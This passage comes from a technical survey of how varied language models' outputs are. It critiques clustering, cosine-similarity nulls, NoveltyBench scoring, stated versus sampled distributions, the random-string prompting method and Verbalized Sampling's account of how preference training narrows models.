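Schaeffer and colleagues emphasize that the methods nearly always find more than two clusters. But the counts for one set of responses range from 4 to 42, and when the original data was sampled down to the size of the new sets, two of the three methods found at most three clusters. With coarse enough settings, two of the methods found exactly two clusters in the full original set. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the coarser geometry of that data rather than a real collapse to two ideas. They may be right, but clustering alone can't show which explanation is correct.

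Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record the *vehicle* of every time metaphor, meaning the thing to which time is compared. In the new data, a river appeared in 604 of 750 responses, or 80.5%. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and 33 other vehicles were rarer. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from. These responses came from five of the 15 models, and 26 of the 37 vehicles appeared only in them. Of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and 5.2% the pickpocket.

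The original responses are even more lopsided. A river appears in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5%, and tapestries and other weaving in 3.3%. They contain 144 different vehicles, but 66 of these appear only in one model's brainstorming lists. Among responses with just one vehicle, 92.0% use the river.

These labels look fairly reliable. A separate instance of the model labeled 100 random responses from each set without seeing the earlier labels. The main vehicle it chose matched an earlier label for all 100 of the new responses and 96 of the original ones. Both labelers were language models, so they could make the same mistakes, but a person can easily check a label such as whether a sentence mentions a river.

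The two-cluster description was wrong because weaving was far less common than the river. Correcting it makes the models look more repetitive in this example. If two people had each received a single-metaphor response drawn at random from the original set, there is about an 85% chance that both would have read about a river. The models did produce many other metaphors, but most users would rarely see any of them.

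The labels also show that cluster counts have little to do with ideas. One analysis with the mixture method divided the new time metaphors into 31 clusters, although four fifths of the responses contained a river, so many of those clusters must differ in something other than the vehicle. Some of the differences may still matter to a reader. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded what each response asserted about time (for example, that no moment can be kept) and found 49 such assertions under "river" in the new data, with an effective number of about 15. Here too, the amount of variety depends on how finely the labeler divides the ideas.

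Time was also a favorable topic for showing collapse. In a separate labeling, Claude Fable 5 assigned one core idea to each of 100 responses per topic, and the most common idea about time accounted for 68% of them. Only "change" was more concentrated, at 71.5%, and "the Internet" was third at 62.5%. For the other nine topics, the share ranged from 42% for travel down to 23% for nature. Schaeffer and colleagues picked these topics, so the ranking doesn't show where time would fall among the 100 real queries. The survey's main figures don't depend on the time example.

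### Similar compared with what

A cosine similarity of 0.8 means little without a *null comparison*, the value we would expect if the effect in question were absent. Here, that value is how similar different models' responses to one query would be if the models did not converge on the same ideas.

Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of responses to different queries, which had cosines of about 0.1 to 0.2. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this, 99.95% of such pairs scored below 0.8. An average above 0.8 is very high by that standard, but the comparison shows only that the models stayed on topic. Any two writers who answer the same question will produce texts more alike than one of these pairs, which might match a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

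A better null keeps the topic and format fixed and removes only the shared idea. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of responses to the *same* query that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. For 50 queries, they separated the ideas by clustering embeddings, which is partly circular because the clusters come from the distances under study. For 15 queries, they used labels that Claude Fable 5 assigned from the text alone. The two methods gave similar results.

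| Pairs of responses to the same query | Cosine above 0.7 | Cosine above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original min-p test | 81% | 61.2% |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different labeled ideas | 54% | 20% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs that express different ideas would count as converging at the 0.8 threshold. This accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent convergence, because the original pairs exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels.

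We can use this to roughly estimate how often two responses share an idea. If we assume that every pair with a shared idea has a cosine above 0.8, which gives the lowest estimate, about half of all pairs must share an idea to raise the proportion above 0.8 from 20% to 61%. That is roughly the overlap we would see if one idea accounted for about 70% of the responses and the rest all differed. If the starting proportion is 32% instead of 20%, the estimate falls to 43% of pairs. These estimates are crude because the 61% comes from the min-p test and the other figures come from a subset of the models and queries. Still, they suggest that a lot of idea-level repetition remains after the correction.

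The threshold also doesn't mean the same thing for every query. Under the clustering method, the typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one query to 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50. A single cutoff will therefore miss repeated ideas on some queries and count different ideas as repeats on others. Cosine is also only a modest guide to whether two responses share an idea. Given two pairs of responses to the same query, one that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the pair that shares an idea has the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

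The stricter null may be slightly too strict because all of its text comes from language models. If models share habits of phrasing, two responses with different ideas will look more alike than two people's would, and subtracting that similarity hides some of what the models have in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of this across topics. Unrelated responses from the same model had a median cosine similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for different models. They couldn't determine whether shared style matters within a topic because they had no human responses.

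The finding that the 50 most similar responses come from about eight models also lacks a null to compare it with. If similarity didn't depend on which model wrote a response, the 50 would be a random draw from the 1,250 and would come from about 22 of the 25 models. (The chance that such a draw misses a given model is about 12.5%, and 87.5% of 25 is 21.9.) Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models remain fairly distinguishable by this measure. Nobody has measured the number for 25 writers who really think differently, which is the comparison we would need.

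### A null built from similar prompts

Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, tried a different comparison and avoided embeddings when comparing the stories themselves. The data are 51,240 stories that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from 10,248 shared prompts. An existing dataset describes each story by features such as the narrator's position, the order of events and the way the conflict ends. Sedaghat Payam used 213 of these features to calculate a distance between stories, and then the index

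RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

where D_same is the average distance between two models' stories from the same prompt, and D_matched is the average distance when the second model's story comes from a different but similar prompt. The index averaged 0.409, which means that stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer. Leaving out the features that seemed most closely tied to each prompt barely changed the result.

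The "similar" prompts were often not very similar, though. On average, a prompt's closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.67. When Sedaghat Payam required closer matches, the index fell from 0.397 with no minimum cosine to 0.352 at a minimum of 0.70 and 0.250 at 0.75, which left only 690 prompts.

The index measures how much closer two stories become when they share an exact prompt instead of an approximate one, so the last figure doesn't show how much convergence remains once the prompt's influence is gone. If the two prompts were identical, D_matched would equal D_same and the index would be zero, even if all five models wrote the same story every time. People who wrote from the same detailed prompt would presumably get a positive score too. Sedaghat Payam describes the result as relative to the chosen comparison, not as a tendency of the models independent of the prompt. The study confirms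 that unrelated prompts are a poor baseline, but it can't show how much of the remaining similarity is collapse.

### Other prompts and the number of ideas

The conclusion about training matters most to the question of whether variety is lost or suppressed. If changes at the time of use can't restore variety, the models may have lost it. Jiang and colleagues tried one such change, min-p, and it didn't help much. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence that other methods would fail, especially prompting.

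They also doubt that min-p was a fair test. Schaeffer and two coauthors had earlier reanalyzed the human ratings that min-p's developers collected and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. If min-p doesn't increase variety in general, we should expect it to fail here too.

Jiang and colleagues offer evidence of how training might cause the problem, though they did not show that any change in training would work better. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores of *reward models*, the models that grade answers during post-training. Agreement was clearly lower among responses that people had rated about equally good. A reward model that prefers one of several equally good answers could teach a chat model to give only that one.

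This is plausible, but the drop in agreement is weak support for it. Correlations tend to fall when the items being compared are nearly equal, because small errors in the ratings then outweigh the real differences. Even a perfectly fair reward model would show some drop. The experiment also did not test whether the reward models preferred the common ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested prompts directly. Their baseline was "Write a metaphor about" followed by the topic, and they fixed five alternatives in advance:

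- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for originality
- an instruction to be a poet known for startling imagery
- an instruction to work out what most language models would write and then do something else

Each of the 15 models answered every prompt 50 times per topic. None of the prompts supplied a vehicle, so any new ideas had to come from the models.

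Embedding diversity rose under all five, but how much depends on the measure. The poet prompt gave the largest increases when Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the responses of all the models. The average distance between responses, which is essentially the score D from earlier, rose from 0.341 to 0.443, or by 30%. The *participation ratio* more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. It is defined as

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

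where λᵢ is the variance of the embeddings along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over k directions and is zero elsewhere, the ratio is k. A related measure, the effective rank, which applies the effective-number formula to the same variances, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer responses can't explain the gains, since the poet prompt produced responses about a quarter *shorter* than the baseline's.

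The participation ratio tripled, but it counts the directions in which responses vary, not how far apart they are. A pool of river metaphors with many tiny differences in wording can therefore score very high. In the baseline data, when Schaeffer and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, time had the shortest average distance of the twelve topics and also the highest participation ratio. They explain that the small variations around the river metaphor point in many directions. Because the measure ranks one of the most repetitive topics as the most varied, we can't use it to tell whether a prompt produces more ideas.

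The prompts did less to separate the models. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's responses into one typical direction and compared those directions across models. The distance between models rose by 4% under the unexpected-domain prompt and fell by 3% to 12% under the other four.

To find out whether the number of ideas had risen, Claude Fable 5 labeled 100 responses per topic for the baseline, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid what other models would write. It did this twice with different samples. An idea counted only if it appeared in at least 10 of the 100 responses.

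| | Baseline | Poet | Avoid the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of all responses | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Most common idea, share of classified responses | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The effective number of ideas rose slightly, but the change was far from statistically significant (the smallest p-value on any idea count was 0.39). The share of responses that fitted none of the counted ideas roughly doubled, from 20% at baseline to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore claim more embedding diversity and a less dominant leading idea, but they don't claim more ideas.

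How much the prompt increases variety depends on what those unclassified responses contain. They may be dozens of fresh metaphors, each too rare to reach the minimum of 10, or variations on familiar ideas that the labeler couldn't place. I used the published averages to make a rough calculation for each extreme. If every unclassified response has its own idea, the effective number of ideas rises from about 8 at baseline to about 20 with the poet prompt, taking 40% as unclassified. If all the unclassified responses form a single group, it rises only from about 4.3 to 4.5. The published figures therefore can't show whether the two-sentence prompt more than doubles the variety of ideas or barely changes it. Reading a few hundred of the unclassified metaphors could settle the matter without much work.

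The fall in the leading idea's share is better supported, because it also appears among the classified responses alone. Schaeffer and colleagues identified the most common idea separately for each prompt, so the share would not have fallen if every model had just moved from the river to the same second choice. The models can evidently spread their answers more widely than they do by default, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that their variety is lost. This doesn't show that they can produce close to the full range of good metaphors. Startling imagery is easy to produce if it doesn't have to make sense, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

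### The revised paper and the missing human baseline

The text of *Artificial Hivemind* has changed since Schaeffer and colleagues quoted it. The first version, dated October 27, 2025, refers to two primary clusters and introduces the similarity of unrelated responses "as a baseline". In the second version, dated October 6, 2026, Jiang and colleagues write of two "visually prominent regions" and treat the figure for unrelated pairs only as a reference for scale. This revision, made at most a few weeks after the re-examination, dropped the two claims that the labels and the stricter null had undermined, so people who cite the paper for either claim are relying on the first version.

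The two groups agree on the averages. Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models and got almost the same result as Jiang and colleagues, with an average cosine of 0.805 between a model's responses to one prompt, so the newer models were no more varied by this measure. Both groups also agree that the river dominates the metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation and that they did not establish what causes the similarity.

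Neither group has a matched set of human responses, and without one it is hard to say how much of the repetition is specific to models. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. If most people asked for a metaphor about time would also write about a river, the models are reproducing a human habit, perhaps in exaggerated form. Models may also acquire the habit before post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 base model produced "river" 87% of the time when the prompt imitated the start of a chatbot's reply.

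Sedaghat Payam cites work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models and found that the models' answers resembled one another more than the people's did. This makes it less likely that the similarity in the survey comes entirely from shared questions, but it doesn't show how similar people's answers to the survey's own queries would be.

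Human answers to the prompts may be hard to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid crowdworkers to answer three of the prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they left the results out.

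## Asking for a random or a different answer

NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. For part of it, the researchers wrote the human answers themselves instead of paying crowdworkers. The benchmark applies the functional-equivalence rule described earlier.

The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, in four categories: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many correct answers (such as naming a capital city in Africa), creative writing, and opinions (such as the best car to get in 2023). The other 1,000 are real requests from WildChat that GPT-4o classified as allowing several answers. Its classifications matched the researchers' own labels on 85 of 100 test prompts.

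The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times, in separate conversations at a temperature of 1. A classifier then sorted the ten answers into groups of equivalent answers. The number of groups, from 1 to 10, is the *Distinct* score. To build the classifier, the researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of those judgments. The classifier compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

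GPT-4o's answers show the kind of repetition the score is meant to detect. When asked five times to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, it suggested Silvermist twice and Silver Mist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist once each. When asked for the best car of 2023, it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times, in slightly different words. The eight people who answered the same prompts gave eight different names (Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg) and eight different cars, though one was a 2025 model and so didn't fit the question.

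A model could get a high Distinct score by writing ten kinds of nonsense, so the benchmark has a second score, *utility*, that also takes quality into account:

U = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and uᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer, which a reward model grades from 1 to 10. The term nᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to an existing one. The constant p, set to 0.8, is the assumed probability that a user who has read one answer will ask for another, so later answers count for less. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10.

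These are some of the scores from the original test of 20 models:

| Model | Distinct (of 10) | Utility (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

All of these models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues noted that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell from 5.66 to 3.03 as the models grew. But GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini (2.65), as did the 405-billion-parameter Llama compared with the 70-billion one (2.49). Some of the variety in the smallest models also came from bad answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest Distinct score, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's.

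### How far to trust the count

The paper gives two figures for the classifier's accuracy on 100 pairs, 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. The 79% figure is probably right. Both passages report an F1 score of 0.811, which equals 2T / (2T + E), where T is the number of equivalent pairs the classifier recognized and E is its total number of errors. An accuracy of 79% means 21 errors, and T = 45 then gives an F1 of 0.811, but no whole number T gives that score with the 29 errors implied by 71%. The appendix also mentions choosing a cutoff for the classifier. If the researchers chose it on the same 100 pairs, even 79% is slightly optimistic.

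Because the classifier is only 79% accurate on pairs, its group counts can be quite far off. If it randomly misjudged 20% of pairs, both equivalent and different, ten equivalent answers would get an average Distinct score of about 2.0 instead of 1, because some repeats would start new groups. Ten different answers would get about 5.5 instead of 10, because each new answer has to be judged different from every existing group. The real scores range from 1.76 to 6.74, which is wider than 2.0 to 5.5, so the mistakes can't be spread that evenly. The classifier presumably has little trouble with five recommendations of the same Toyota and more with two similar stories. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the difference between 2.8 and 3.2 may not be, and 2.88 is only a rough count of GPT-4o's ideas.

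Researchers still use NoveltyBench, and its newer protocol replaces the classifier. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) compares training methods on a subset of 100 prompts, using version 1.1 of the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to group and grade the answers. In one setup, training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, reduced both the number of distinct answers and utility in all three runs. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a method that adds context to the request, and reports a 28% higher Distinct score for GPT-4o mini. Both results concern particular methods, so they are a poor guide to how varied the leading chat models of late 2026 are by default.

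### Four ways to ask again

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a user could get more variety by asking differently. They took Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and collected eight answers to each of their 100 handwritten prompts in four ways:

- *Resampling*: the same prompt in separate conversations.
- *Paraphrasing*: a differently worded version of the prompt each time.
- *System prompt*: a standing instruction that began "You are a producer of unique answers" and told the model to give each user a novel one.
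- *In-context regeneration*: a request for a different answer, with all the earlier answers still in the conversation.

Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only a little. In-context regeneration brought all three models to roughly the level of the eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the people on utility.

This is good evidence that the models' variety was suppressed rather than lost, at least for eight answers to fairly short questions. The user asked only for something different, without suggesting any names or cars, and the models gave about as many distinct answers as eight people had.

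But it isn't evidence that eight users would get eight different answers, because all eight answers came from one conversation. Regeneration is more like asking one person to keep thinking of new names for the same horse, and most people could manage eight. A group of eight people is a better comparison for resampling, where every answer comes from a fresh start, and the models did much worse on that.

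Zhang and colleagues also discuss whether one model *should* be as varied as eight people. Someone who thinks the RAV4 is the best car will name it every time, and few would consider that a fault, but a population will name many cars. A model used by a large population may therefore narrow what people hear even if it is no more repetitive than any one of them. Users want variety in a die roll, but some would prefer a consistent answer when they ask for a car recommendation.

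The human group also has problems. All eight were authors of the paper and worked or studied at the same institution. They argue that such a similar group gives an approximate lower bound on human diversity. But they also knew what the benchmark was for, which weakens the argument because people writing answers for a study of variety have a reason to avoid obvious ones. "Oolong" and "Greg", for example, are unusual names for a mountain filly. Their answers could be more or less varied than those of eight strangers, and the paper has no data to settle which. The utility comparison is weaker still. Many of the human answers were a single word, while the models added a sentence or two of explanation, which a reward model trained on chat replies may well score higher.

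The failure of the system prompt also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that asking for creative outputs "does not work very well", because the researchers tried only one such instruction, on three models. Schaeffer and colleagues' poet prompt did make the leading metaphor less dominant in newer models. Still, a model told to be unique has no record of what it told other users, so it has to choose at random to answer differently.

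### One airport out of 300

Random choice is easier to study than storytelling because the options can be fixed in advance and there is no plot to classify. GPT-4o's five rolls of the make-believe die were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. People are not very good at choosing randomly either. None of the eight authors rolled less than a 7, which would happen about 6% of the time with a fair die.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, ran a larger test while studying how language models distribute travelers from a given airport over 300 US airports. To decide how to ask, they tried two methods in a pilot with Llama 3.3 70B and departures from Indianapolis. In one, they asked for a single destination 300 times, in separate calls. In the other, they asked the model to write out a probability for each destination.

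| Method | Temperature | Different destinations | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choices (300 calls) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Single choices (300 calls) | 1.0 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Stated probabilities (20 calls) | 0.2 | 35 | 3.97 |
| Stated probabilities (18 calls) | 1.0 | 34 | 4.25 |

At the lower temperature, the model chose Chicago O'Hare all 300 times. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago's other airport, Midway, the remaining 3%, an effective number of about 1.1 destinations. If all the other airports together had even a 1% chance, the probability that none would appear in 300 calls would be only about 5%. Yet when the same model stated its probabilities, it put 54% outside the top five, and the effective number was about 19.

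The paper says that a single call produced 34 or 35 destinations. This seems to be a mistake, because the note to its table describes the figure as a count over all the calls. Elsewhere, the paper reports 32 destinations from 20 calls for Indianapolis and 19 from one call, which is still far more than two.

The pilot covers one model and one departure airport, but two larger studies found a similar gap in newer models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models with records of human behavior in economic games and a personality survey. They obtained each model's distribution in two ways, by asking it repeatedly for individual responses and by asking it once to describe how the whole population responds. The next table shows the error for the first round of the games, measured as a *Wasserstein distance*. This is roughly how far responses would have to move on average,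 on a scale of 0 to 100, to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

| Model | Repeated responses | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

For the three chat models, the stated distribution was about three to four times as accurate as the repeated responses, which seem to have varied little. In one of the games, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. All nine commercial models in the study had exactly the same error on it, 25.8, most likely because they all chose the same amount nearly every time.

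The exception was Centaur-70B, a Llama model that researchers trained on data from psychology experiments. Its repeated responses were closer to human responses than those of any of the three chat models, but it was bad at describing the distribution.

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings together 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning, with questions such as how much a person is to blame for an accident. The researchers ran models on these experiments repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and measured how much the responses to each question varied. GPT-5.2 showed 72% as much variation as the human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. For Gemini, they also tested whether ten repeated responses or a distribution stated by the model better matched the human responses. On the text experiments, the median error was 0.29 for the repeated responses and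 0.11 for the stated distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. The stated distribution was closer in 91% of those experiments. Part of this difference comes from the small sample, since ten responses would miss some of the human variation even if the model sampled perfectly. The sample size doesn't explain why Claude's responses varied so much less than GPT's.

### Was the model asked to be random?

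All three studies have the same weakness as evidence about random choice, because the two methods put different questions to the model. A request for one destination is naturally a request for the best guess, and O'Hare is a reasonable guess every time. Huang, Diggans and colleagues likewise describe the single choices as the model's point estimate. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt for repeated responses tells the model that it is *a* participant, while the prompt for the stated distribution tells it to estimate the responses of a group rather than answer as one participant. The first prompt doesn't tell the model to play a different participant each time, and a model that always plays the same one will vary less than a group of different people. Wu and colleagues accept that the two methods measure distinct quantities.

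Several BehaviorBench tasks ask the model to predict how a person of a given age, sex and race will answer a survey question. The most accurate prediction for an individual is usually near the middle of the plausible answers, so good predictions will vary less than people's actual answers. Huang, Xie and colleagues report that the leading general-purpose models reproduced 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation on average. Some of that shortfall would appear even if the models predicted individuals as accurately as possible.

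A fair test requires telling the model to choose at random and giving it the probabilities. Misaki and Akiba (2025) did this with five models in *String Seed of Thought*. For example, they asked each model to choose heads with 30% probability and tails with 70%. They made the request in 100 separate conversations and ran the whole experiment ten times. The ordinary prompt let the model reason before it answered.

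GPT-4o chose tails every time. (The paper doesn't state this directly, but it follows from GPT-4o's average error of exactly 0.30, with no variation between the ten runs.) With nine options, one with a target probability of 36% and the others 8% each, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the most likely option almost every time. A model that repeats the target probabilities in its reasoning and then picks the option with the largest one has the numbers right but treats an instruction to sample as a question about which option is most likely. So the gap remains when the request is explicit, at least in these models. They did better with a fair coin, where neither side is more likely, although GPT-4o's results were still about 17 percentage points away from an even split on average.

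### A random string as a substitute for dice

Misaki and Akiba's remedy is a prompt that makes the model create its own source of randomness. The model works through three steps:

1. It writes a long string of characters that looks random.
2. It uses the whole string to make its choice, by any method it likes.
3. It gives the answer.

Suppose the string is "k7Q", although a real one would be longer. The standard numerical codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. To choose heads with a probability of 30%, the model can divide the sum by ten and count a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 as heads and any other remainder as tails. Here the remainder is 3, so the answer is tails. The prompt doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, but the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to come up with it for equal probabilities and often used a more elaborate formula for unequal ones.

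It may seem odd that a model that can't pick heads 30% of the time can write a random string. The randomness in both cases comes from the software that samples each token. When the model answers directly, almost all of the probability is on one word, so the sampling has nothing to choose between. In a string of arbitrary characters, many characters are plausible at every step, and each one adds a little randomness. The characters don't have to be equally likely, because adding them up evens out the biases. For M options with equal target probabilities, where M is a prime number, Misaki and Akiba prove that the remaining bias is at most

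[√(M − 1) / 2] × Π (2dᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how far the remainder of the i-th character's code is from being uniformly distributed, and the product runs over all the characters. Take a coin flip decided by whether the sum is odd or even. If each code is odd 70% of the time, dᵢ is 0.2, and ten characters reduce the bias to ½ × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.00005. This proof assumes that the characters are independent of one another, which a model's characters aren't. A second proof allows them to depend on one another as long as each remains hard enough to predict from those before it, but it requires a more complicated calculation than a sum.

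The next table shows the average error, which is the percentage of answers that would have to change to match the target. Even a perfect random number generator would have some error with only 100 draws. The last column shows an estimate of that error from the standard sampling-error formula.

| Target | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, string | DeepSeek-V3, ordinary prompt | DeepSeek-V3, string | Perfect generator |
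|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% heads, 70% tails | 30.0 | 10.8 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Nine options, one at 36% | 63.3 | 22.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 | 10.6 |

The string removed most of the error, though both models were still clearly worse than a perfect generator. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before they answer, came close to perfect. Across the five models and five sets of probabilities, a related error measure fell by 51% to 99% in 24 of 25 cases. The exception was QwQ-32B with a fair coin, where the model was already nearly perfect.

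Misaki and Akiba also tried giving DeepSeek-R1 a new random string instead of having it write one. This helped too, which suggests that the model mainly lacked a source of randomness. Using 50 paraphrases of the request with the options in random order worked well for equal probabilities but less well for unequal ones. Shuffling the options can cancel out a habit of picking the first one, but it can't make a model pick the less likely option 30% of the time.

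With this method, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the arithmetic wrong. A model may also use only the first character of its string, so if that character is usually the same, the answer usually will be too. DeepSeek-R1 played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. It lost on average without the string and roughly broke even with it, which is about the best random play can achieve.

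### From coins to stories

For open-ended requests, Misaki and Akiba changed the prompt slightly, telling the model to use the string to produce one diverse response. They tested it with DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, with eight answers per prompt. Their baseline already told the model to try to give a different answer each time. These are the results for the 100 handwritten prompts:

| Method | Distinct (of 8) | Utility (of 10) |
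|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Baseline, temperature 0.8 | 5.03 | 5.52 |
| Baseline, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string, temperature 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

On the 1,000 WildChat prompts, the string raised the Distinct score from 3.39 to 5.25 and utility from 4.08 to 4.86. Both gains are larger than those on the handwritten prompts, but the researchers didn't try the higher temperatures or paraphrases on WildChat. On the handwritten prompts, raising the temperature to 1 gave more than half of the string's gain in variety, and slightly higher utility. Paraphrasing also helped DeepSeek-R1 more than it had the three older models.

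Unlike in-context regeneration, the string works across separate conversations, with the same prompt for every user. It therefore increases the variety that different users would get, which a request for "a different one" and the instruction to be unique had done little to improve. The string contains no ideas, so the names and plots come from the model.

Misaki and Akiba found from the model's written reasoning that it usually listed candidate answers and used the string to pick one. For creative writing, it more often set up a template and used the string to fill in parts such as a character or a place. This can easily produce the same plot with a different hero. NoveltyBench's rule should treat such stories as the same, but the classifier may not have counted them that way, since stories are probably among the harder cases for it. The Distinct score for creative prompts rose from 4.60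 to 5.90, but someone would have to read the stories to tell how much of that increase came from new plots.

### Knowing the options and choosing among them

A model can know many options even when it gives only a few as answers. Llama chose only two airports in 300 calls, but the probabilities it stated show that post-training hadn't erased the others. Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested on tasks that included naming a US state, relies on the same reasoning.

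The evidence doesn't support treating the stated distribution as the model's real one, hidden by post-training. A model can learn from text how people usually behave, and report it, without ever having behaved that way itself. Centaur suggests that the reverse is also possible, since it imitated people fairly well but described them badly. Wu and colleagues note that Centaur was trained from a base model, whereas the other models in their study had been trained to follow instructions. Base models do tend to be better at random choice than the chat models made from them, so post-training may well weaken sampling. Testing this requires sampling from the base model, because a chat model's description of a distribution doesn't show how the base model samples.

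Stated distributions can also be wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues didn't compare their distributions with real travel data, and the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models gave the same most likely destination for only 30% of 20 traveler profiles. Anyone who uses a broad but inaccurate distribution to restore variety will also get its errors.

The random string is stronger evidence of suppression because it changes what the model produces. When DeepSeek-R1 chose among given options, its choices went from badly skewed to nearly perfect with no change to its weights, so by the definition used here, it hadn't lost the ability to choose in the right proportions. The string works around the skew without fixing it, since direct answers are as skewed as before. This distinction makes little practical difference to a user, but it may explain why people disagree about whether the variety is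 "in" the model.

For open-ended requests, the method can only spread the choice over answers that the model comes up with, and a test with eight answers is too small to show how many different ones there are. Assuming that every answer is equally common gives a rough estimate. Eight random draws would give about 4.6 different answers on average from a pool of 6, and about 6.1 from a pool of 13. These are close to DeepSeek-R1's scores without and with the string, so the string had about the same effect as doubling the number of answers in use. This estimate ignores the classifier's mistakes and the large differences between prompts. It would take hundreds of answers per prompt to find out whether the pool ends at 13 or has a long tail of rarer answers.

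## Verbalized Sampling and the claim that prompts restore variety

In Verbalized Sampling, a user asks a chat model for several responses to one request, each with a stated probability. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in a paper that came out in October 2025 and appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They argue that collapse happens because human raters prefer typical text, and training on their ratings pushes chat models toward typical answers. They also argue that asking for a distribution of responses gets around the problem. These two claims need separate evidence, because the prompt could work for a different reason.

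### How a taste for typical text could narrow a model

In preference training, a model learns to write responses that earn a high reward, and the reward reflects people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues assume that it has this form:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α ln π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is a response, and u is the response's real quality. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model writes y in response to x, and α is the extra credit that raters give to typical text regardless of its quality. ε is noise that depends only on the request, so it doesn't affect which response raters prefer.

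Training looks for a model π with a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the *KL divergence* between π and the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a large β keeps the chat model close to the base model. The best π is known to be proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into an extra power of π₀:

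π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(u(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

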